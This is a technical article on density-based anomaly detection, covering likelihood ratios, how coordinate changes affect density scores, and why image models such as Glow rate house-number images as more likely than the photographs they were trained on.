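# Density-based anomaly detection and the limits of modelling outliers as a class

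## Density scores, thresholds and what counts as an outlier

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not belong with the rest, such as a cracked casting on a production line or a fraudulent card payment. It is also called outlier detection or novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection when the aim is to protect a trained classifier from unfamiliar inputs. Density-based methods learn from ordinary examples alone. They estimate how densely those examples are packed in each part of the input space, and flag a new input if it falls where they are sparse.

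In *PatchFlow*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system to detect defects in die-cast valve bodies, with support from the carmaker Stellantis. They trained it on 78 of their 112 photographs of sound parts. A network that had already learned general visual features turns each photograph into a 96-by-96 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. A second model then learns which lists are common among sound parts. The detector measures how far each patch in a new photograph departs from that pattern, and the worst patch sets the score for the whole part. A part whose score crosses a threshold counts as defective.

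In the test, the detector passed all 34 remaining sound parts and flagged 33 of 36 defective ones, without having seen a defect in training. But the defects were nails that the researchers had placed on the valve bodies at random. Nails are probably easier to spot than the pits and blisters that spoil real castings.

The 78 photographs are the *normal data*, also called in-distribution data, which are the examples a detector learns to regard as ordinary. An *outlier* is an input that did not come from the source of the normal data. *Density* is probability per unit of volume, not a probability itself. If the diameter of a drilled hole varies around 10 mm with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, the density at 10 mm is about 4 per millimetre, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Adding up the density over a range of diameters gives the probability that the diameter falls in that range. The density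 that a trained model gives an input is the input's *likelihood*. Likelihoods are often very small, so people usually work with their logarithms.

The *score* is the number the detector compares with its threshold. A common choice is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), which Dietterich (2021) calls surprisal, a term from information theory, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*. In an example from his lecture slides, he draws 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on (2, 2), in which the two coordinates tend to rise together, and fits a Gaussian to them. The fitted mean has a surprisal of 2.2. The point (3, −2) has a surprisal of 9.6, although its first coordinate is only one standard deviation from the centre and its second only two. The point is unusual because it combines a high first value with a low second one, so checking each coordinate separately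 would have missed it.

Setting the threshold takes no outliers either. One scores a batch of normal inputs and puts the cut where, say, 95% of them pass.

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, considered neural networks in industrial use, particularly one that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Such a network may do well in trials and then receive an input unlike anything in its training data. Bishop's remedy, as restated in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), is to fit a density to the training inputs and make no prediction where that density is low, because the network was probably trained on too few examples there to be reliable. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) similarly modelled the normal states of a medical signal and used the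 model to find epileptic seizures.

### Rare inputs and foreign ones

An anomaly can be defined by its low density or by its origin, and these are different properties. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define an anomaly as any x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the density of normal data and τ is a threshold. Dietterich defines it as a point that comes from a different process than the normal data.

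Ruff and colleagues illustrate the distinction with photographs of cats. A dog among them comes from a different source, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, comes from the right source and is merely uncommon. A density score may flag both, and the score alone can't distinguish them. It may also flag neither, since a dog whose fur resembles a particular cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than some breeds of cat are to one another. Ruff and colleagues ignore the distinction because they consider the methods for finding the two essentially the same. That is reasonable when discussing methods, but anyone counting errors needs the distinction, because flagging the dog is a success and flagging the LaPerm is a false alarm.

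False alarms are built into the procedure. A threshold that passes 95% of normal inputs flags the other 5%, so a factory line making 10,000 good parts a day would set aside 500 of them.

A rule that keeps 95% of the probability leaves open which 5% to flag. In the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability, but so does everything below 1.645, and so does everything outside the interval from about −0.063 to 0.063. Keeping that last region would mean flagging the values closest to the mean, where the density is highest. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) uses this example to point out that infinitely many regions qualify. For instance, one can cut any share of the 5% from the left tail and the rest from the right.

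Bishop's rule selects the first region. It flags every point whose density is below about 0.058, which leaves the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability. In more dimensions, it leaves the region with the smallest volume. Minimizing volume is a reasonable choice, but volume depends on the coordinates used to record the data. The ideal score would be a likelihood ratio, the density of an input among outliers divided by its density among normal data, but normal data provide only the denominator.

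### New content and new conditions

An input can also differ from the normal data in ways that call for opposite responses. *Semantic shift* is a change in what the input shows, typically a class of object missing from the normal data. *Covariate shift* is a change in how things look while their labels stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers to detect outliers, says a detector should catch only semantic shift. A familiar object in poor light should pass, since the classifier ought to recognise it anyway. The same paper calls outliers *near* when only their content is new, and *far* when their general appearance is new too, which makes them easier to catch.

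A score that measures departure from the normal data responds to both kinds of shift. In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) tested a detector that scores each patch of an image by its distance from the most similar normal patch, which is closely related to a density score. On photographs of bottles, he set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of the undamaged ones. When he added random noise to the images, it flagged all of them. Detectors that estimate a density are vulnerable to the same problem. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that for MSFlow, one such detector, a measure of how well it locates defects fell by 51.1% when the test images came from mixed lighting.

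The practical way to avoid flagging harmless variation as anomalous is to include it in the normal data from the start. According to *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of industrial inspection, the normal set has to cover legitimate differences in lighting, material, camera exposure and production batch. This helps only with variation that the people collecting the data thought to photograph.

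### Models that supply a density

A single Gaussian is too inflexible to fit most data. A *Gaussian mixture* adds several together, p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ), where each component has its own centre μₖ, spread Σₖ and weight πₖ, and the weights sum to one. The components might correspond to the usual operating states of a machine. Classical estimators do fairly well in a few dimensions, but the number of examples that flexible ones need for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. Using neural networks is an attempt to avoid this problem.

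*Autoregressive models* put the parts of an input in order and predict each part from those before it. The parts are pixels in an image and words or pieces of words in a text. The likelihood of the whole input is the product of the predicted probabilities: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A *variational autoencoder* assumes that a short hidden code z lies behind each input x. One network, the decoder, describes how codes produce inputs. Computing p(x) exactly would mean summing over every possible code, so a second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution q(z | x) of likely codes, and training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

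log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, an average over the proposed codes, rewards accurate reconstruction of the input. The second penalizes codes far from p(z), the distribution the model assumes in advance.

*Normalizing flows* avoid the bound. A flow is an invertible function f that carries each input to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, and training shapes f so that the points from normal data follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density q. The *change-of-variables formula* then gives the density of x exactly:

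log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume around x. For the drilled hole from earlier, the function f(x) = (x − 10)/0.1 turns diameters into standard Gaussian values and stretches lengths tenfold. The standard Gaussian has density 0.4 at its centre, so the density at 10 mm is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

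In a useful flow, f is a long chain of steps, each of which must be easy to invert and have a determinant that is easy to compute. A common design leaves one half of the input unchanged and uses it to compute how to scale and shift the other half. The valve-body detector is a flow of this type, applied to descriptions of patches.

To train a *diffusion model*, one gradually adds noise to examples until only noise remains, and trains a network to predict the noise so that the process can be reversed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes two ways to compute a density from such a model. The first uses the training objective, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as in a variational autoencoder. The second replaces the random noising with a deterministic path through the same distributions and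 tracks the change in volume along it, which gives the log-likelihood itself, up to numerical error.

Training each of these models maximizes the likelihood of the normal data, or a lower bound on it, and this objective has no term for outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models of three of these types can even assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

### Two ways to grade a detector

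Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, and a higher score means a more unusual input. The five normal inputs get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The five outliers get 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Here there are 25 ways to pair an outlier with a normal input. The outlier scores higher in all but two pairs, in which outliers scoring 5 and 6 fall below the normal input scoring 7, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that normal inputs tend to score higher than outliers.

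*FPR@95* is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. With only five normal inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to be just above 7. Two of the five outliers score below it, so FPR@95 is 40%. One odd normal input raises the threshold above the scores of those two outliers, though it lowers the AUROC only slightly.

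Some authors define the 95% the other way round. In his slides, Dietterich sets the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and counts the false alarms among normal inputs. On the same ten scores, the threshold then falls just below 5, and the false alarm rate is one normal input in five, or 20%.

### Why not train on outliers?

A factory usually has some defective parts that it could use for training. If defects formed a class, as cats do, an ordinary classifier could learn to separate them from sound parts, but this approach has two difficulties.

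Outliers differ from one another. The inspection benchmark MVTec AD covers 15 categories of object and surface, and *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) counts 73 types of anomaly among its 1,258 defect images, or about 17 images per type. A single detector can also perform differently across types. On aero-engine blades, Muhamath's basic detector reached an AUROC of 0.89 for damage labelled "breakdown" in the dataset and 0.54 for damage labelled "ablation", against the same 490 normal images. When he filtered out deviations that spread across the whole image, the AUROC rose to 0.66 for ablation and fell to 0.78 for breakdown.

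The other difficulty is that the training data do not represent future outliers. Dietterich describes a project that judged the health of streams from the insects living in them. Its classifier was trained on 54 classes and was right about 90% of the time on insects from those classes. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the nets also bring up pebbles, leaves and litter. In 2011 the team estimated that, at the threshold where the two kinds of error were equally common, the classifier would confuse new classes with known ones about 20% of the time. Dietterich considers the classifier unusable until someone solves that problem.

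Ruff and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the definition of an anomaly as anything that is not normal, which means labelled examples rarely represent an "anomaly class" in full. They note that known anomalies can still improve detection considerably, and that a machine's typical failures may be worth modelling in their own right. A large enough collection would cover the variety of anomalies if it came from the same source as future outliers, but there is no guarantee of this for faults that have not happened yet. Training a classifier on a thousand more valve bodies with nails on them would help it detect nails, but not necessarily other faults.

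## What a density threshold assumes about outliers

Nobody knows in advance how future outliers will be distributed. Anyone who did could work out the best score exactly and compare the density score with it.

### The best score for known outliers

Let p(x) be the density of normal data, a(x) the density of outliers, and ε the share of all inputs that are outliers. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input x is an outlier:

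P(outlier | x) = ε a(x) / [ε a(x) + (1 − ε) p(x)].

Dividing the top and bottom by ε a(x) turns this into

P(outlier | x) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − ε)/ε) · 1/r(x)], where r(x) = a(x)/p(x).

The probability that an input x is an outlier depends on x only through the likelihood ratio r(x), and it increases with r(x). Ranking inputs by r(x) therefore ranks them by how likely they are to be outliers, whatever the value of ε.

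For example, suppose the normal data come from the standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), and the outliers from N(2, 1). The ratio of outlier density to normal density is then r(x) = exp(2x − 2), which increases with x. If 1% of inputs are outliers, an input of 2 has a 7% chance of being an outlier and an input of 3 has a 36% chance. If 10% are outliers, the chance at 3 rises to 86%, but 3 still ranks above 2.

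By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other rule can catch more outliers for the same number of false alarms. To prove this, let A be the set of inputs with r(x) > t, and let B be the set that some other rule flags with no more false alarms than A. The quantity a(x) − t·p(x) is positive everywhere in A and nowhere else, so its total over A is at least its total over B. The total over a set is the share of outliers caught minus t times the share of normal inputs flagged. Since B flags no more normal inputs than A, A must catch at least as many outliers.

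The lemma holds at every false alarm rate. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the usual measures of a detector depend only on how it trades false alarms against missed outliers, so the likelihood ratio is the best score by any of them. This is true whether the outliers come from a new class, a corruption of the data or a different domain.

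If each rule in the example flags 5% of normal readings, the ratio rule flags readings above 1.645 and catches 64% of the outliers. The density rule flags readings below -1.96 or above 1.96 and catches 52%. Half of its false alarms are in the left tail, which contains only about 4 in every 100,000 outliers.

The AUROC of each score is the probability that it ranks a random outlier Y above a random normal reading X. The ratio ranks the outlier higher when Y > X. The difference Y − X has mean 2 and variance 2, so this happens with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian value falls below z. The density score ranks the outlier higher when |Y| > |X|, or equivalently when Y² − X² = (Y − X)(Y + X) is positive. Both factors have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent because X and Y have equal variances. The product is positive when the factors have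 the same sign, which has probability 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

The density in this calculation is exact, so a poor fit cannot explain the gap between 0.855 and 0.921, and a worse fit can even close it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the same pair of distributions and ask which Gaussian N(μ, 1), taken as a model of the normal data, would detect the outliers best. The true value μ = 0 fits the normal data best, but the AUROC keeps rising however far left μ moves. Most of the gain comes early, and a model centred on −1 already reaches 0.919. It does so by treating the right-hand side as more suspicious than the left, which is information the exact density lacks.

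### When density alone is the best score

Järve and colleagues work out when a density score gives the same ranking as the likelihood ratio. The ratio must depend on x only through p(x) and must fall as p(x) rises, so any two inputs that are equally dense among normal data must also be equally dense among outliers. Outliers from N(2, 1) break this condition because they are about 3,000 times denser at 2 than at −2, while normal readings are equally dense at both points.

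Uniformly distributed outliers satisfy the assumption behind a density threshold. If a(x) equals a constant c wherever normal data can occur, then r(x) = c/p(x), and the input with the lowest density is always the most suspicious. Bishop had already observed that the best decision in this case is a threshold on density. Järve and colleagues extend this result to the whole ranking of inputs, and therefore to AUROC. They regard uniformity as a possible assumption when nothing is known about where outliers will appear.

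The assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed is a strong one in high dimensions. Choosing every pixel of an image uniformly at random produces something like television static, so under this assumption nearly all outlier images would be static. A dog among cats or a nail on a valve body looks nothing like static.

The density score is optimal when outliers are uniformly distributed, but it can also be optimal when they are not. Suppose that inliers come from N(0, 1), half of the outliers come from N(2, 1) and the other half come from N(−2, 1). The ratio of outlier density to inlier density is then e⁻² cosh(2x), which rises with distance from zero in both directions, so the density score is still optimal. Its AUROC is 0.855 on each half of the outliers, and therefore on the mixture.

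If outliers could fall on either side, no score can guarantee an AUROC above 0.855. The AUROC on an equal mixture is the average of the AUROCs on its two halves, and no score can average more than 0.855. The ratio built for N(2, 1) scores 0.921 on the right but only Φ(−2/√2) = 0.079 on the left. Density scores 0.855 on both sides, which is 0.066 lower than the ratio on the right but far higher on the left.

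Ranking by density helps only when outliers tend to lie farther from the mean than normal data. Suppose normal readings follow N(0, 1) and outliers follow N(0, 0.1²), as might happen when a sensor jams near its average reading. An outlier is then Y = 0.1Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of the normal reading X. The density score ranks the outlier as more anomalous than the normal reading when |X/Z| < 0.1. Since the point (Z, X) lies in a uniformly random direction from the origin, this happens with probability (2/π) arctan(0.1) = 0.063. The likelihood ratio for these outliers is 10 exp(−49.5x²), which is highest at zero, so ranking by it reverses the density ranking and raises the probability to 0.937.

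The table collects the AUROCs for normal data from N(0, 1).

| Outliers | Density score | Ratio built for N(2, 1) | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1) | 0.855 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| N(−2, 1) | 0.855 | 0.079 | 0.921 |
| Half from each of these | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.855 |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.920 |
| N(0, 0.1²) | 0.063 | 0.500 | 0.937 |

Li and colleagues write that, in general, knowing the density of normal data gives no information about the likelihood ratio. That is correct if outliers may have any distribution. The first four rows show that under the modest assumption that outliers fall on the outskirts, density is a decent score even when nobody knows which outskirts. The case in the last row also matters in practice, because particle physicists often look for an unknown particle as an excess of events in the middle of the ordinary range. Kasieczka, Mastandrea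 and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, warn that if the signal lies in the bulk of the background, methods that look for rare events may miss it however many signal events there are.

### Density as a comparison with a reference

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make the role of the uniform distribution explicit. They start from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated" and observe that concentration has to be measured relative to something. Their framework therefore compares Q, the unknown distribution that generates the data, with μ, a known reference distribution. The density h of Q with respect to μ is the factor by which Q is more concentrated than μ around each point. A point x is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ for a chosen level ρ.

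Changing μ changes h, so μ and ρ together determine what counts as an anomaly. Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume that μ is uniform. People who use these methods choose only ρ, and may not notice that μ is also a choice.

Finding the region where h exceeds ρ turns out to be an ordinary classification problem. Label points from Q as +1 and points from μ as −1, and mix them so that a share s = 1/(1 + ρ) comes from Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at x carries the label +1 is

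P(+1 | x) = s h(x) / [s h(x) + 1 − s].

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ. The best classifier therefore accepts the points where h is above ρ and rejects the others.

In the running example, if μ is uniform from −10 to 10, its density there is 0.05, so h(x) is 20 times the standard Gaussian density and a cut at ±1.96 corresponds to ρ = 1.17. The equivalent classification problem has 46% normal readings and 54% uniform ones. Its best classifier accepts the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, wrongly rejecting 5% of the normal readings and wrongly accepting 19.6% of the uniform ones, for an overall error of 12.9%. If μ is instead N(2, 1) and the normal data stay the same, then h(x) = exp(2 − 2x) and the anomalous region becomes everything to the right of some point.

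Steinwart and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds in the limit. A sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error if and only if the regions they accept approach the true region, with the mismatch measured by μ. Computing the mismatch requires knowing the true region, but the classification error can be estimated from a test set of normal data and the known μ. Researchers can therefore compare detectors without real outliers, provided they agree on μ.

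The result also justifies the old trick of generating artificial points, labelling them as anomalies and training a classifier to separate them from the data. Steinwart and colleagues used it to train a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. If the artificial points are drawn uniformly, the number needed grows quickly with the dimension. When normal data occupy the middle half of the range in each of 20 coordinates, only about one uniform point in a million lands in that region, so the classifier has almost nothing from which to learn the boundary.

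### What happens when the coordinates change

Whether data are spread uniformly depends on the coordinates used to describe them. For example, temperatures spread evenly in degrees are not spread evenly in the logarithm of degrees. Le Lan and Dinh base their criticism of density scores on this dependence. They assume a perfect density model throughout, so estimation error cannot explain the failures they describe.

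Le Lan and Dinh begin with an analogy to classification. A photograph of a cat may be stored as a grid of pixels, a compressed file or an encrypted file. If the conversion is invertible, each version contains the same information, so a classifier with unlimited data and capacity should give the same answer from any of them. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the result of anomaly detection, given unlimited data and capacity, should likewise not change under any continuous invertible change of representation, because being an anomaly is a property of the object and not of how it was recorded.

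Density scores violate the principle. By the change-of-variables formula that normalizing flows rely on, the density in a new representation f(x) is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where |det J(x)| is again the local stretching of volume. Stretching a region thins out the data there, and squeezing it packs them together. A linear map stretches by the same factor everywhere, so switching from millimetres to inches leaves the ranking alone. A nonlinear map can stretch some regions more than others and so reorder the points.

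One such map removes the ranking. For a single measurement, it replaces each value by its percentile, z = Φ(x) in the running example. Percentiles of normal data are uniform between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and every reading receives the same score. The AUROC against outliers from N(2, 1) drops from 0.855 to 0.5, although the percentiles still determine the original readings. For several coordinates, the map replaces the first by its percentile, the second by its percentile among points with the same first coordinate, and so on. This method, called the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, works for any density that is positive on a convex region.

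Le Lan and Dinh then show that a change of coordinates can produce any density ranking. Given a continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number, the change keeps every coordinate but the last and replaces the last with the integral of p/s along it. This map stretches volume around x by p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x).

For example, on N(0, 1), let s be 0.1 between −0.063 and 0.063 and 1 elsewhere, with the steps slightly smoothed. In the new coordinate, the middle interval holds 5% of the probability and has length 0.5, while the other 95% occupies a length of 0.95. A rule that flags the least dense 5% now flags the readings closest to the mean. It catches 47% of the outliers from N(0, 0.1²), of which the original density rule caught practically none, but misses nearly all of those from N(2, 1).

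A second result shows that, in two or more dimensions, requiring the data to follow a fixed distribution in the new coordinates, such as the Gaussian that a normalizing flow maps data to, does not prevent this. For any two points, one dense and one sparse, we can map the distribution to a uniform one and then rotate the space around the midpoint of the two points, by half a turn at their distance from it and by less and less farther out. The rotation exchanges the points but preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform. Reversing the first map restores the original distribution with the densities of the two points swapped. Knowing that the data are Gaussian in a learned representation therefore does not determine which inputs lie near the Gaussian's centre.

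The likelihood ratio is immune to all of this. Under the map f, the densities of outliers and of normal data both change by the same factor:

[a(x)/|det J(x)|] / [p(x)/|det J(x)|] = a(x)/p(x).

The determinant cancels, and each input keeps its ratio whatever the coordinates.

By the same cancellation, density scores are optimal in any space where outliers are uniform. Järve and colleagues defend density scores on this ground and conjecture that such a space always exists. For outliers from N(2, 1), the map z = Φ(x − 2) makes the outliers uniform between 0 and 1. The density of normal data in z is then exp(2 − 2x), the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so thresholding it gives the full 0.921. But the map was built from the outlier distribution, so anyone able to construct it could have used the likelihood ratio directly.

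### Are the usual coordinates arbitrary?

Reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected Le Lan and Dinh's paper, mainly because they did not accept the invariance principle. In a commentary that recounts the rejection, appliedAI TransferLab sides with the reviewers and uses a story about an unlucky experiment to explain why.

Some scientists know that the state of a new particle is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high. They want to find that interval. Their instrument only shows which of two particles has the higher state, so for each particle they record the fraction of others that fall below it. These fractions are percentiles, which are uniformly distributed wherever the interval lies, so no amount of this data can locate it.

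A method that obeys the invariance principle must return the same answer whether it is given the actual states or the percentiles. It cannot find the interval from the percentiles, so it cannot find it from the states either, even though a simple histogram of the states would reveal the gap. For a single measurement, any invariant method that learns only from normal data amounts to choosing in advance which percentiles are anomalous. appliedAI TransferLab concludes that the principle is too strong, because distance in the recorded coordinates often carries information about which things are alike.

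Shell No5's *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes a weaker requirement, that the density should not change under transformations known not to matter. For instance, rotating a whole cloud of interacting particles should not change its score. The score may still change under an arbitrary distortion that no one would apply.

This complaint is fair for the more elaborate constructions. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design input features to defeat a density score. Some nonlinear changes are also harmless. Recording the drilled holes described earlier by area instead of diameter hardly changes their ranking, because the stretching factor differs by only 4% between 9.8 mm and 10.2 mm, while the density falls by a factor of more than seven from the centre to either of those values.

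Other common changes of coordinates do affect which points are flagged as outliers. Kasieczka and colleagues studied simulated Large Hadron Collider events that each produce two jets of particles, and described each event by the jets' masses, m₁ and m₂. Because these masses vary over a wide range, physicists often take their logarithms first. This multiplies the density by m₁m₂, a factor 100 times larger for an event whose jets are both ten times heavier. The team fitted a normalizing flow to ordinary events in each set of coordinates and selected the 1% with the lowest density. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

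They also trained a classifier to separate ordinary events from a mixture of ordinary events and signal, which amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio. The classifier performed equally well in both sets of coordinates, unlike the flow. In a simpler test with Gaussian data, the flow ranked the signal below the background after the map tanh(x + 2), and the classifier was again unaffected. Applying that map to N(0, 1) moves the densest point to about x = 2, where the outliers from N(2, 1) are centred, and the AUROC of the exact density falls to about 0.14.

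Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that needs no change of coordinates. They generate 15,625 pixels in ordinary red, green and blue values. Nearly all are close to black, spread over a cube with sides of length 10. About one in a thousand is white, and these are packed into a cube with sides of length 1. The black region has a thousand times the volume and about a thousand times the probability, so the two densities are about equal. A third group, about one pixel in 10,000, is a dark grey that the eye can barely distinguish from the black, and its density is ten times lower. Ranking the pixels by their exact density therefore singles out the grey ones as anomalies, whereas a viewer would pick out the white ones. The example is artificial, but it uses the same coordinates as most image models.

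Le Lan and Dinh answer the objection by arguing that if the coordinates carry knowledge about anomalies, people should state that knowledge and defend it. Pixel values, for example, reflect how camera makers tuned their sensors and processing for purposes unrelated to outliers. Le Lan and Dinh prefer to score inputs by a ratio between the density of normal data and that of an explicit background distribution. Bishop's rule is then the special case in which the background is uniform, much as in the framework of Steinwart and colleagues. Several corrections to the likelihood score amount to choosing a different background.

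The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The story of the unlucky experiment undermines the principle, but it also confirms Le Lan and Dinh's point that normal data cannot identify anomalies without outside knowledge. Making the background explicit doesn't remove the need to think about coordinates either. The ratio is invariant only after someone has chosen the background, and a physicist who chooses a uniform one must still specify whether it is uniform in mass or in the logarithm of mass. Kasieczka and colleagues recommend trying several sets of coordinates, since none is best for every signal.

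## Why image models rate unfamiliar images as more likely

The calculations so far assumed an exact density, but a real detector uses a model fitted to a finite set of examples. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a normalizing flow on photographs of animals and vehicles and found that it gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Most of the explanations proposed since then are compatible, but researchers disagree about whether a perfect model of the photographs would do the same.

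### House numbers among animals and vehicles

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes such as dogs, horses, ships and trucks. The house numbers came from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Images in both sets have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The flow was a small version of Glow, a design by Kingma and Dhariwal. The team trained it on CIFAR-10 alone and then computed the likelihood of test images from both sets. They trained another Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have the same format.

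They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. The unit comes from data compression. An ideal code built on a model uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. Fewer bits therefore mean a higher likelihood. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per value. (A flow gives densities rather than probabilities, but adding a little noise to the pixel values during training makes the two roughly comparable.)

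| Images tested | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| The training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 | – |
| MNIST digits | – | 1.833 |
| A single flat colour (mid-grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

An image of a house number takes, on average, 1.075 fewer bits per value to encode than a new CIFAR-10 photograph. Over 3,072 values the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the flow assigns the average house number a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the average photograph of the kind it was trained on. The whole histogram of house-number likelihoods lies to the right of the histogram for photographs, so a few unusual images cannot account for the difference.

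The effect also appeared with other training sets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to the portraits. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet. Nalisnick and colleagues also saw the effect in models other than flows, finding it on both of the original pairs with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. House numbers had the higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left the gap almost unchanged.

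Any explanation of the inversion has to account for why it occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on digits gives images of clothing a lower likelihood than digits.

### Which part of the likelihood is to blame

The change-of-variables formula makes a flow's log-likelihood the sum of a Gaussian part and a volume part. When the team computed them separately, the Gaussian part was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, which is more or less as it should be. The volume part was so much higher for house numbers that their total was higher too.

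That made the volume term seem to be the cause, so the team removed its influence by building a Glow model whose coupling steps could shift values but not rescale them. This made the volume term the same for every image, but the model still assigned higher likelihoods to the house-number images.

The constant-volume flow is also simple enough to analyse. Take the average image x₀, which is roughly the same for both datasets, and approximate log p around it to second order. If the means are equal, the first-order terms cancel and the difference in average log-likelihood is

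E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ ½ tr[C (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)],

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀ and the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. In a constant-volume flow with a Gaussian of variance σ², keeping only the variances of individual pixels, this becomes

(1/2σ²) [α₁² (61.9 − 49.6) + α₂² (59.2 − 52.7) + α₃² (68.1 − 53.6)].

The numbers are the pixel variances of CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the three colour channels, summed over the image, and the αs depend on the flow's weights. All three brackets are positive and the squared αs cannot be negative, so the flow rates SVHN's house numbers as more likely whatever weights it learns. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign, which explains the asymmetry.

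Images of house numbers have about the same mean as the photographs and vary less around it. The same was true of the jammed sensor in the previous section, and the density score ranked its readings almost backwards. The problem is far worse in high dimensions. If normal data follow a standard Gaussian and outliers follow one that is 10% narrower, the density score has an AUROC of 0.47 in one dimension, close to guessing, and practically zero in 3,072 dimensions.

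Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea by moving the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihoods of both datasets. Their approximation is crude, as they acknowledged, because it treats the model as a single smooth peak and ignores correlations between pixels. It is therefore unlikely to fully explain how a flexible flow behaves.

### Dense regions that are almost empty

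The follow-up paper *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that the paradox comes from expecting samples to fall where the density is highest. In high dimensions, samples usually fall elsewhere.

Consider a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −(3072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2,

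which is highest at the centre. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared standard Gaussian values, each averaging 1, so it comes to about 3,072. Samples therefore lie about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, nearly all of them within two or three units of that distance. The log-density at the centre is 3072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits), while the log-densities of the samples themselves vary with a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

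Density is high at the centre, but the region around it has very little volume. Volume grows so fast with distance from the centre that the chance of a sample landing within 70% of the usual distance is below 1 in 10¹³⁵.

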